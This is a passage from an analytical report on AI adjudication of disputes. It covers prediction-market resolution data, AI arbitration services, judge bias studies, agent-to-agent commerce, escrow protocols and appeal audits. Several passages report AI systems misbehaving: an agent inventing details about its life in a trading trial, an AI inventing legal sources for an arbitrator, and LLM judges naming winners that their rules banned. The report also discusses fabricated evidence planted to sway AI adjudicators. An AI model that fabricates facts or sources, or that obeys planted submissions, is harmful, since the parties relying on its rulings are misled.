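The same data can be used to design the fourth step, in which a program decides whether a person should see the case. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models agreed and whether their average confidence was above the median of 0.91.

| Models' answers | Average confidence | Questions | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | High | 563 | 12 | 97.87% |
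| Unanimous | Low | 415 | 102 | 75.42% |
| Split | High | 46 | 20 | 56.52% |
| Split | Low | 165 | 69 | 58.18% |

The models' confidence helped indicate whether they were right only when they agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right barely more than half the time, no matter how confident the models were.

The strictest rule settles only the first row automatically. This covers 47% of the questions, with 12 mistakes, and leaves 626 for people to decide. At ten minutes each, those would take about 104 hours, compared with 198 hours for all 1,189. Settling the second row automatically as well would leave people only 211 questions but add 102 mistakes, or about one for every four additional questions settled automatically. That looks like a poor trade when the questions involve large sums.

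The strict rule also reduces accuracy if people would have answered more than 97.87% of the easy questions correctly. Polymarket's first approved proposers were right 99.7% of the time, although they could choose which markets to propose and when. Kota chose the dividing line and measured the result on the same questions, so the rule may do slightly worse on new ones.

The example market would probably settle less than 47% of its disputes this way, because its 150 daily cases are ones on which two people already disagree, while most of Kalshi's questions have a clear answer by the time they close. If a fifth of the disputes produced a unanimous and confident ruling, the software would settle 30 a day and the staff would still have to decide 120.

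The 12 mistakes are hard to find because no warning sign distinguishes them from the other 551 rulings, but the losing side has good reason to look. *Evidence Markets (2026)* proposes a market in which an AI judge provisionally accepts or rejects a piece of evidence and gives its reasons. Any participant can then stake money to challenge the decision within a set time. The design still treats the judge as a central point of failure, and challenges have the usual weakness that somebody must be able to afford the stake.

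### When the rule or the evidence gives no answer

Kota's models had to answer "Yes" or "No" even when their sources could not settle the question. UMA's bot can also answer "too early", which was the outcome of 54% of UMA votes, but an option to abstain helps only if the model uses it.

*Cherry-pick Override (2026)* tested AI models as judges that could label the evidence on a claim as conflicting. The models used this label less often than they should have, and chose a side instead. This finding depends on the labels in the test data, and two human readers with the same instructions did not agree on which cases counted as conflicting. It may be unfair to expect a model to make a distinction that people cannot agree on, but an operator that relies on the model to send cases with conflicting evidence to staff will still miss some.

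A rule can also fail to settle a case even when all the facts are known. Suppose the example market tells its adjudicator to consider the condition of the camera, the honesty of the listing and the speed of the complaint. The first two favor the buyer and the third favors the seller. If the rule does not specify how to weigh them, the adjudicator cannot derive a ruling from it.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, built 1,345 conflicts of this kind. They gave the judges the exact score on every criterion, so misreading the evidence could not explain any errors. Six models without a separate reasoning stage made no mistakes on easy controls, such as cases where one side was ahead on every criterion. But in the conflicts, between 9% and 81% of the time depending on the model, they named a winner that the rule did not support. In all 577 cases where the choice stayed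 the same when the order changed, the model had picked the side ahead on more criteria, which the instructions explicitly banned.

Models that reason before answering did far better, making 2 such errors in 9,720 judgments when given an explicit rule. But reasoning could not supply a trade-off that the rule had left out. The operator still has to decide whether an honest listing outweighs a late complaint. Until it decides, it should instruct the model to report that the rule does not cover the trade-off and pass the case on.

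### AI arbitration services

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute agree to accept a neutral person's ruling, called an award, which courts will usually enforce. The best-known AI arbitration service comes from the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit founded in 1926. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch on 3 November 2025. The service took two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The developers trained it on the association's past construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts.

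It has since opened to commercial cases of the same simple form. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the service. If either refuses, the case follows the ordinary process.
2. Each submits its claims, arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
3. The AI sets out the key issues, and a human arbitrator reviews and edits them.
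4. The AI analyses the issues, and the arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues it.

The AI's draft has no effect until the arbitrator issues an award. The parties never see the AI's analysis or draft, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged. Because people who approve a machine's work often miss its errors, the association could reassure the parties by publishing how often arbitrators change the draft's result.

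Few results have been published. The American Arbitration Association now says the service cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%, and describes similar figures as "early results". But its fact sheet (American Arbitration Association, 2025) gave savings of more than 35% in cost and 20–25% in time in October, before the service opened. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the service had still not issued its first award in March 2026, so the original figures cannot have come from cases it had decided.

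The association also told Bloomberg Government that the service could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 (*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*). That would be a reduction of 40–50%, twice the advertised one, but none of these figures measures whether the awards are correct.

An award signed by a human arbitrator can still be overturned if the arbitrator left some of the judging to an AI. On 22 April 2026 the Superior Court of Quebec overturned an award in a dispute between an association of care homes and a public health body. The arbitrator had relied on legal sources that an AI had invented. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court held that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes the case as apparently the first in which a state court has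 set aside an award drafted by AI.

The ruling does not forbid arbitrators from using AI. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that an award may stand if the AI played only a minor or secondary part. In this case the invented sources formed the core of the reasoning. A careful arbitrator could have caught them in minutes by looking them up. A mistaken judgment about which witness to believe can't be caught that way, which is one reason to limit the first AI services to disputes over documents.

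### Neutrality is separate from accuracy

Unlike some of UMA's voters, an AI model has no financial stake in the outcome, but it may still favour one side. Suppose two AI adjudicators each decide 1,000 of the market's disputes and get 100 wrong. The first makes 50 mistakes against buyers and 50 against sellers, while the second makes all 100 against buyers. Although both are 90% accurate, buyers should not accept the second.

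Legally irrelevant facts can influence a judge. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested this by repeating with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The case was an appeal against a war crimes conviction, in which sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant. The four versions varied whether the defendant was remorseful or defiant and whether the precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal point) supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

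The human judges gave precedent less weight than the law required and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done in the same experiment. Tests with other models largely confirmed the result. The case was based on a real one that GPT-4o may have encountered in training, but its answer changed with the precedent, which would not have happened if it had simply recalled the outcome.

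This result is encouraging for an online market, where strangers may tell sad stories in a dispute over a broken camera. Posner and Saran are more cautious about whether it makes the model a better judge, since most people would not let law students decide such appeals. A judge who departs from a rule may be showing favouritism or may have noticed that the rule produces an injustice. An online market can reasonably prefer strict rule-following, because it can rewrite a bad rule for everyone more easily than a court can.

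The order of the submissions should not matter either. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested this in "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) by asking models to compare two answers and then swapping their order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Newer models may do much better, and an operator can easily check. Suppose the market runs 1,000 old disputes twice, once with the buyer's statement first and once with the seller's, and 60 rulings change. If the buyer's complaint normally comes first, any advantage from going first always goes to buyers. Randomizing the order would divide that advantage between buyers and sellers, but those 60 rulings would still depend on chance. It would be better to run every case in both orders and send staff the ones where the rulings differ, which at this rate means nine a day.

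The effect of writing style on rulings is harder to test. A company with a legal department will send in a tidier account than a buyer who writes in a second language. The operator can rewrite a sample of statements, changing the polish but not the facts, and check whether the rulings change. It can also make both sides fill in the same short form. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models used as evaluators tended to score their own text higher than other text, so a seller who drafts a reply with the same model that will judge it might gain an advantage without intending to.

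A more direct conflict of interest arises if one party supplied the model. Suppose a large camera dealer offers the market a free AI adjudicator trained on the dealer's own customer-service records. The model may be accurate on most disputes but still have learned to treat the dealer's refund policy as standard. The dealer could also change the model after the market had tested it. For an AI adjudicator, the checklist's questions about appointment and removal become who chose the model, who wrote its instructions and who can update either. Participants should be able to see the instructions and the version number, and neither side in a dispute should control them.

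An independent supplier can still give one side an advantage by selling it practice runs with the AI adjudicator. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as its AI arbitrator to produce a simulated decision from one party's submissions. This may help people settle weak cases early, but a party that can afford many simulations could learn which version of its argument gets the best result. The simplest safeguard is to offer both sides the same number of simulations.

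Finally, someone may create evidence to sway the model. In the Kalshi test, all three models read the same search results, so one convincing false article could have misled them all. Kota did not test this, but suggests that an article that fooled only two of the three would split the vote and send the case to a person. A rule that names its sources reduces the risk, and the operator should treat everything the parties submit as a claim to verify, never as an instruction to the adjudicator. When millions of dollars depend on a ruling, a person should check the sources even if the models all agree.

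### Whether the losing side accepts the ruling

The winner of a dispute rarely objects to the adjudicator. Research on courts has long found that losers are more willing to accept a decision when they think the procedure was fair, so an accurate AI adjudicator could still fail if losers did not believe their arguments had been considered.

"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, 2022) reports experiments in which members of the public read about legal proceedings and rated those before a human judge as fairer than those before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI proceeding included a hearing and when the AI's decisions were easier to understand. However, these people were rating other people's cases and had no stake in the outcome. An operator who wants to know how its own participants will react could randomly assign small disputes to an AI or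 a human, then ask the losers how fair they found the process.

A survey publicised in the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it considerably more than those who don't. Experience may build trust, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to start using it. The survey covered people who work on cases for a living, and a trader who has just lost $2,000 may feel differently.

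Quinn Emanuel attributes the AI arbitrator's lack of awards partly to the need for both parties' consent. Once a dispute has begun, a party that benefits from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure, whether a human or an AI runs it, so the refusals do not prove distrust of AI. Online platforms usually avoid the consent problem by putting the procedure in the terms that everyone agrees to on joining. But few people read those terms, so agreeing to them is not evidence that users accept the procedure.

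People's acceptance of a ruling is also a poor measure of its quality. Kota cites an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A buyer who reads a fluent explanation of why the seller was right may give up a good appeal. The explanation should therefore identify the rule and the evidence that decided the case so the buyer can check them.

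### The European high-risk category

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act include AI intended to help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a specific case, or to be "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". The Act's introductory notes, which guide its interpretation, limit the dispute resolution category to procedures whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. This includes binding arbitration but generally not a mediator's suggestion that either side can ignore.

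An AI system that drafts awards would therefore probably be high-risk if a European arbitration service used it, even if a human signed every award. Software that only sorted documents or removed names might not be, because the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The example market's adjudicator falls between these two cases. If its ruling is the final decision on who is legally entitled to $300, it may well be high-risk. If it only determines who holds the money until the buyer and seller settle the matter elsewhere, it is less likely to be.

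It is harder to tell whether Annex III covers adjudicators in prediction markets and games, because its wording does not settle either case. An adjudicator that decides whether a president wore a suit applies the terms of a contract, and it is debatable whether this counts as resolving a legal dispute. A game company that bans a cheater is enforcing its own rules rather than acting as a third party between two players.

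Once Article 14 applies, an operator could not run a high-risk adjudicator that nobody can override, however accurate it had been in tests. The introductory notes go further for courts, where AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision.

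## Settling disputes between AI agents that trade

Suppose an AI agent buys the $300 camera for a person, and another agent sells it for a shop. If the camera arrives broken, the adjudicator must establish the same facts as before. But the agents may have made the deal in under a second, along with hundreds of others, and nobody can sue either agent.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes running agents' trade on blockchains, shared records that no single company controls. One agent might perform millions of tasks a day, each worth a fraction of a cent. If one task in 10,000 led to a dispute, a million tasks a day would produce 100 disputes. At ten minutes per dispute, people would spend about 17 hours a day on sums too small to matter. An agent can also write a complaint in seconds, so a firm could dispute every payment. Automatic rules therefore have to settle the small disputes, leaving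 people to handle the large ones.

Agents are also easy to copy and rename. In Xu's design, an agent issues its own identity, starts trading immediately and can later use its record of past work as collateral. This design has the problem of cheap pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick described. One firm could also secretly run the buyer, the seller and half of the referees.

Xu points out that an agent cannot be sued or made to testify, and faces no real consequence beyond termination. A ruling therefore has to apply to a person or firm. Before admitting an agent, the example market's operator could require a verified person or firm to register it and accept responsibility for its debts. Bans and unpaid judgments would then apply to the owner, who would gain nothing by renaming the agent.

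This works in a market where one operator sets the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, compares such a market with a more closed setting and a more open one. A company that runs all the agents in a system can control them directly, while agents that meet on the open internet have no central authority over them, so any one organisation can do less by itself there.

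Agents may also hire other agents, and a buyer can hardly check the whole chain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, suggests "liability firebreaks", which are set points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human buyer for new authority. Accepting liability protects the buyer only if a firm that can pay backs the agent.

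### Trials with real goods and money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company let AI agents trade its employees' belongings in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a budget of $100. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week and closed deals without prior human approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

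The company also ran three versions of the market that did not count. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model received $2.68 more on average, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The weaker model sold a broken folding bike for $38, while the stronger one sold it to the same buyer for $65.

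People did not seem to notice the difference between the two models' deals, rating their fairness at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker one's, a split that could easily be due to chance. This is a problem for any system that relies on complaints. A poor bargain is not a breach of contract, but people who can't recognize a bad price may also fail to notice a breach.

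The traders in the trial were colleagues who would meet face to face, so they had little reason to cheat. Even so, one agent invented details about its life while arranging a day out with a dog. If an agent invented details about a camera it was selling, the buyer would have a valid complaint. Anthropic says the trial's lack of human involvement does not reflect how it thinks people should deploy agents.

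Card companies are testing agents with real payments. Visa (2026) extended its test programme from Europe to Asia Pacific and Latin America in April. Visa says each payment in the European tests was tied to a verified user's explicit instruction and secured with a passkey, a sign-in credential kept on the user's device.

Much other research uses simulated traders. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a test environment from Microsoft, simulates a market with synthetic customers and businesses. It measures how well agents serve them and how easily others can manipulate the agents. Researchers can use it to find faults before anyone loses money, but it can't show how a real customer would react to a problem such as a broken camera.

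### One purchase through an escrow protocol

Agents can already pay for small digital services. Under x402, a payment standard that began at Coinbase, an agent requests data, receives a price, signs a payment and gets the data in a single exchange. The payment is final, which is acceptable for a database lookup but not for buying a physical product such as a camera.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, propose a way to handle larger purchases. They work for XDC AI, which would run the first version. In their draft of 31 August 2026, the camera purchase would go like this:

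1. The buyer sets a spending limit for each purchase and another for a longer period. The agent's digital wallet enforces both, even if someone else takes control of the agent.
2. The agent asks for a price. The shop's order system reserves the camera, and the agent receives a signed offer that fixes the price, the deadlines, the kind of delivery evidence and the refund terms.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that exact offer, and the $300 moves into escrow. If anybody has changed a term, the offer's digital fingerprint no longer matches and the escrow rejects the payment.
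4. The shop ships the camera. The operator's software, which is connected to the shop's order system, signs a receipt with the tracking number.
5. The operator submits the receipt's fingerprint, and the escrow pays the shop. With the 1.5% fee that the draft uses as an example, the shop gets $295.50.
6. The buyer can challenge the payment for a limited time. An arbiter hears the challenge and can order a refund.
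7. If the shop cannot ship, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can take the money back once the hold expires.

The deadlines matter because the shop's reservation and the escrow run on separate clocks. If the escrow expired while the shop could still ship, the shop might send the camera just as the buyer took back the $300. The protocol therefore requires

*t*(ship) + *M* < *t*(hold) ≤ *t*(stock) − *δ*.

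Here *t*(ship) is the last moment to ship, *t*(hold) is when the escrow expires, *t*(stock) is when the reservation ends, and *δ* allows for differences between clocks. The margin *M* covers the time needed to send and finalize a payment, plus *δ*. Suppose the shop reserves the camera until 3 pm, *δ* is 30 seconds and *M* is five minutes. The escrow must expire by 2:59:30, so the shop has to ship before 2:54:30. If the operator is still too slow and the payment fails after the shop ships, the operator owes the shop the money.

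The kind of evidence depends on what the agent is buying.

| Evidence that releases the money | Time to challenge | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| A result that a program can verify | None | Digital assets |
| A receipt signed by the operator's software | About 24 hours | Shipped goods, travel |
| A statement signed by the seller | About 72 hours | Home repairs, custom orders |
| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

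A signed receipt can still be false. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the receipt for shipped goods does not prove a carrier took the parcel.

There is a more serious gap for the broken camera. The shop gets paid when it ships the camera, and that payment starts the 24-hour challenge window. If the parcel takes three days, the window closes before the buyer opens the box. The buyer can still ask for a refund for at least 30 days, but the shop's own system calculates the amount, so one of the two parties would decide the most ordinary dispute in the example market. An operator could fix this by starting the window when the carrier records delivery and letting the arbiter consider the camera's condition.

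The draft handles speed better. Suppose the operator guarantees up to $100,000 of a shop's possible refunds, and the total is already $90,000. If 100 agents each ask for a $1,000 quote at the same moment, a simple check would approve all of them, and the total could reach $190,000. The protocol prevents this by reserving the amount as soon as it issues each offer, so only ten are approved.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that when one AI agent does work for another, the result should stand unless the client challenges it, much as on Polymarket. The working agent posts a bond before it starts. To challenge the result, the client must post a matching bond within a dispute period. If software can't resolve the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error found after the dispute period still damages the working agent's reputation.

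A bond gives the client something to collect without having to find the agent's owner, but only up to the amount posted. A matching bond can also shut out small claimants. Tomašev and colleagues don't suggest an amount, a length for the dispute period or a way to choose the panel. If the panel consisted of copies of one AI model, its members would probably make the same mistakes.

### Whether code can be the court

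A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. Xu argues that for agents it can serve as "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system". In Xu's example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in the contract. The second agent submits a mathematical proof that it ran the computation correctly. The contract checks the proof and pays, so the agents don't need to trust each other or file a lawsuit.

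The argument is convincing for that example, because the proof settles the only question in dispute. It is much less convincing for a logo, a translation or a camera, because no program can tell from a tracking number whether the camera's lens was cracked. Mohammadkhani and colleagues note that verifying deliveries cryptographically would require the supplier or carrier to sign for them, which almost no ordering or booking system supports today.

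Some designs add an evaluator, a person or an agent that inspects the work and decides whether to release the money. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes one on Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. Two agents agree on terms, the money and the work go into escrow, an evaluator agent assesses the work, and the contract pays or refunds accordingly. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. Mao and colleagues note that evaluators make it possible to trade work whose quality is a matter of judgment, but also create a new point of attack.

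An evaluator that takes bribes, belongs to one of the parties or has come under someone else's control can release money for worthless work or refuse to pay for good work. The contract will carry out the decision either way. A corrupt evaluator may handle thousands of jobs before anyone notices the problem. Participants should therefore ask the same questions about its appointment, pay and stakes as they would about any other adjudicator. The operator can limit how much money one evaluator may release in a day and delay large payments to give people time to object.

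Code does the routine work of a court well, such as holding the money, enforcing deadlines and paying whoever the judge names. It cannot replace the judge in disputes about quality or collect more than the parties have deposited. If an agent causes $5,000 of damage on a job with a $200 bond, the victim still needs a person or firm it can sue for the remaining $4,800.

How much of this exists varies a good deal.

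| Part of the system | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Instant payments by agents | In use, through x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo |
| Basic escrow that can hold, release and refund | Built and audited by 2026, in a protocol from Coinbase and Shopify |
| Escrow tied to a shop's stock and delivery evidence | Draft, with no results from real use |
| Evaluator agents | In use on Virtuals, with a wider standard in draft |
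| Work bonds, dispute periods and expert panels for agents | Proposed |

The planned first version of the Agentic Settlement Protocol has one seller and one type of purchase. It leaves out arbitration for seller-signed statements and for work whose quality is a matter of opinion, so it will not test the cases where people most need a judge.

### A simulated market that chooses its mediator

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested another way to prevent disputes. They put 18 agents, all running the language model DeepSeek-V3, into a simulated market with three goods. Each agent could make only one of the goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. It therefore had to trade, but it could also take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. They instructed every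 agent to care only about its own total.

Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight arrangements, for 200 rounds each time. In the mediator version, agents first proposed rules for a mediator and voted on them. The rules specified what would happen if both traders used the mediator or only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference or cancel it. Agents then decided trade by trade whether to use the mediator, which was free and prevented cheating when both traders used it.

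From round 51 onwards, the researchers added agents programmed to cheat every time, until there were 16 of them. The table shows the points earned by the average honest agent.

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no programmed cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| A regulator warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
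| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents earned 29% more with the mediator than with messages alone, although they made about a third fewer trades (8,330 against 12,563). They sent 57.8% of their trades through the mediator and made the rest directly, and none of those direct trades ended in cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of using a mediator deterred cheating even in direct trades. It is hard to tell how much cheating the mediator prevented without knowing what share of trades ended in cheating in the messages-only market.

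A victim lost 1 point for complaining and received 3 if the complaint succeeded, while a guilty agent lost 5. An agent that made an invalid complaint lost another 2. Ng and Shen conclude that the fee and the risk of a fine put agents off complaining. That wouldn't explain this market's poor result, which looks discouraging for adjudicators, because a complaints procedure that nobody uses shouldn't lower anyone's score. The market was also already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats had arrived. Something else must have gone wrong, or the run was unlucky.

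The researchers ran each arrangement only once, so the mediator's 15% lead over the second-best arrangement could be due to luck. In later runs, they used AI agents to disrupt the mediated market, and honest agents' totals ranged from 13% below the original result to 14% above it. With that much variation, a repeat could put the second-best arrangement ahead.

The main limitation is that the mediator was part of the simulation, which more runs would not change. It was free, never made a mistake and could not take a bribe. It also had nothing to judge, because every unit of a good was identical and a trade either happened or didn't. It worked like a perfect escrow service that swaps both items at once. The result supports preventing cheating over punishing it where such a swap is possible, as with two digital assets. It provides little evidence about trading goods such as cameras, or about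 how agents built on other models would behave when real owners could lose money.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

An Anthropic employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If the seller had described it honestly and the agent had kept to its budget, an adjudicator would find no breach by the seller, but the buyer would still have paid for a snowboard he had no use for.

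Card networks handle disputed payments through chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the merchant. The outcome traditionally depends on whether the cardholder authorised the payment. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* gives the example of an agent that stays within its spending limit but books the wrong flight. To settle such a case, an adjudicator needs to know what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted it and why it chose that flight. The dispute system does not yet collect this evidence.

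The networks' rules are changing quickly and don't agree with one another.

- Visa's public rules covered agents' purchases by April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by a law firm, they require identity checks and a special payment credential. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that the October 2026 version makes the cardholder responsible for what a registered agent provider does, but sets no procedure for disputes over agents.
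- Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents in April, so FBT Gibbons could only infer the answer from older rules on stored cards and disputes.
- American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The promise protects cardholders, and Chargeflow found nothing on how it treats merchants.

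In practice, a disputed purchase by an agent follows the ordinary rules for online card payments. The merchant loses the money unless it wins the dispute or the payment was authenticated in a way that shifts liability for fraud to the cardholder's bank. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, describes liability as largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud. Chargeflow takes a similar view, though it sells chargeback services to merchants and so has a reason to stress their risk.

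Under Visa's rule, a merchant can argue that the cardholder is responsible for the agent, but under the ordinary procedure the cardholder can still ask the bank for the money back. Neither makes the company that built the agent cover the loss, and Chargeflow found no rule that does. This seems a mistake when the agent caused the error, since that company is best placed to prevent similar errors. If American Express pays for agents' mistakes, it at least has a reason to register only reliable agents.

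Payment protocols mostly provide evidence and leave others to decide who is liable. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which had no widely adopted implementation in early 2026, records the user's goal and spending limit, the agent's selection and the final charge in separate signed documents. If a buyer asked for a working camera and the agent chose one listed "for parts", these records would show that the agent made the mistake. If the listing had promised a working camera, the shop would be at fault. The Agentic Settlement Protocol assigns some losses, such as the cost of a late payment, but if an agent authorises the wrong camera, the only remedy it offers the buyer is the shop's own refund policy.

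Legislators have also not settled who pays for an agent's mistake. The British Treasury's consultation on payments by agents closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November. Until the rules are clearer, the example market should state in its terms who pays, though those terms cannot override consumer law.

### Approval, supervision and time to cancel

Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in November. The models failed 42.8% of attempts, and even the best one failed about one in six. To pass, a model also had to ask enough questions to justify its choice, so some failed attempts may still have led to a reasonable purchase. But a person who delegates large purchases should expect some bad ones.

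Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to get explicit confirmation before any irreversible or high-consequence action. Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026) reports that similar safeguards already apply when ChatGPT pays with a Visa card, including spending limits, mandatory approval procedures and a restriction to approved retailers. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers also want to give final approval themselves.

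Buyers who had to approve every purchase would start clicking reflexively, as users of coding agents have done. A buyer could instead require approval only for purchases that are above $200 or that the seller won't refund. The $200 threshold needs to apply to the combined total of related purchases. Otherwise an agent could buy $2,000 worth of equipment in forty payments of $50 without approval.

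For the other purchases, the buyer supervises and needs time to cancel. If the buyer checks the agent's purchases at the same time every day and the agent buys at random times, a two-hour cancellation period would include the daily check only 8% of the time, and a 12-hour period 50%. The period must last at least 24 hours to always include a check, and the buyer then needs a little longer to read the details and decide, so two days would be a sensible minimum. Waiting two days for $300 costs the shop about 8 cents in interest at 5% a year. If the buyer wants the camera sooner, the shop can ship it at once and accept a return.

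A spending limit protects the buyer between checks. If the wallet allows $500 in any 24 hours and the buyer checks it daily, a faulty agent can spend no more than $500 between checks. A limit of $50 per purchase with no daily total is far weaker, because an agent that made 1,000 purchases in an hour could spend $50,000.

The operator also needs a way to stop payments. In the Agentic Settlement Protocol, two of three keyholders can together pause payments to a suspect seller, but only after a 24-hour delay. The delay prevents the keyholders from suddenly misusing this power, but it also gives the seller another day to collect money from agents that trade around the clock. It would be safer to let one keyholder stop payouts immediately for a few hours and require a second to extend the pause. Buyers could still get their money back when a hold expires, because the protocol doesn't let a pause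 block those refunds.

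## Checking the adjudicator through appeals and audits

Holding a payment or ordering a refund protects participants only if the ruling behind it is right, and some rulings will be wrong. An operator can find these errors in three ways: the losing side can appeal, a second organisation can review the ruling, usually at a participant's request, or somebody can pick closed cases at random and decide them again. Appeals and outside reviews help the people who complain. Only random re-checks let the operator estimate how many errors there are, because nobody with an interest in the result chooses the cases.

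### The trap in overturn rates

Suppose an operator's software makes 100,000 decisions. Participants appeal 1,000 of them, and reviewers reverse 400. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, is 40%. This rate can't be applied to all 100,000 decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. The 400 reversals also undercount the software's errors, because many people with a good case never appeal.

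Now suppose the operator draws 400 decisions at random from all 100,000, and reviewers who decide them again find 20 errors. That suggests an error rate of 5%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.021,

or about two percentage points either way. The software has probably made between 3,000 and 7,000 errors, and the best estimate is 5,000. Even if all 400 reversals were right, appeals corrected only about 8% of the errors and left 4,600 in place.

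An overturn rate can also fall while the system gets better. If the operator makes appeals easier and receives 3,000 of them, reviewers might reverse 900. The rate drops from 40% to 30%, but more than twice as many people get a wrong decision corrected.

In baseball's video reviews, the share of calls overturned depends heavily on who picks the calls to review, so it doesn't measure the umpires' error rate. The Associated Press' *Half of MLB video review challenges led to overturned calls* reports that in one season, teams challenged 1,261 calls and won 50.2% of the time. Umpires started another 173 reviews themselves, and 20.2% of those led to a reversal.

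### Tennis umpires before and after Hawk-Eye

Professional tennis allows a nearly complete audit of its officials because Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, records where balls land whether or not a player challenges the call. Some tournaments were already recording with Hawk-Eye before players could use it to challenge officials, so researchers can measure officials' mistakes both with and without review.

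*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024), first titled "AI Oversight and Human Mistakes", compared 589 men's singles matches played under review with 109 played without it. The matches took place between 2005 and 2009 and included about 474,000 bounces. The study combined the ball locations with records of challenges to work out what the officials had called before any correction.

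Under review, officials wrongly called close balls "in" more often and "out" less often. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the rate of wrong "in" calls was about 25% without review and 8.6 percentage points higher with it. For balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. Across all balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 points, which is small enough to be chance.

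A wrong "in" call is easier for an official to put right than a wrong "out" call. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the challenger wins the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue about that too. Officials seem to have shifted towards the mistake that was easier to put right. Within matches, they also moved away from whichever error Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

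Tournaments did not adopt review at random, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. When Almog and colleagues looked only at events they had observed both with and without review, the gap between the two sides of the line shrank from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap was still in the same direction, and the changes within matches support their explanation.

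Even with cameras and motivated players, challenges corrected only 33.8% of the wrong "in" calls within 100 mm of the line and 21.6% of the wrong "out" calls.

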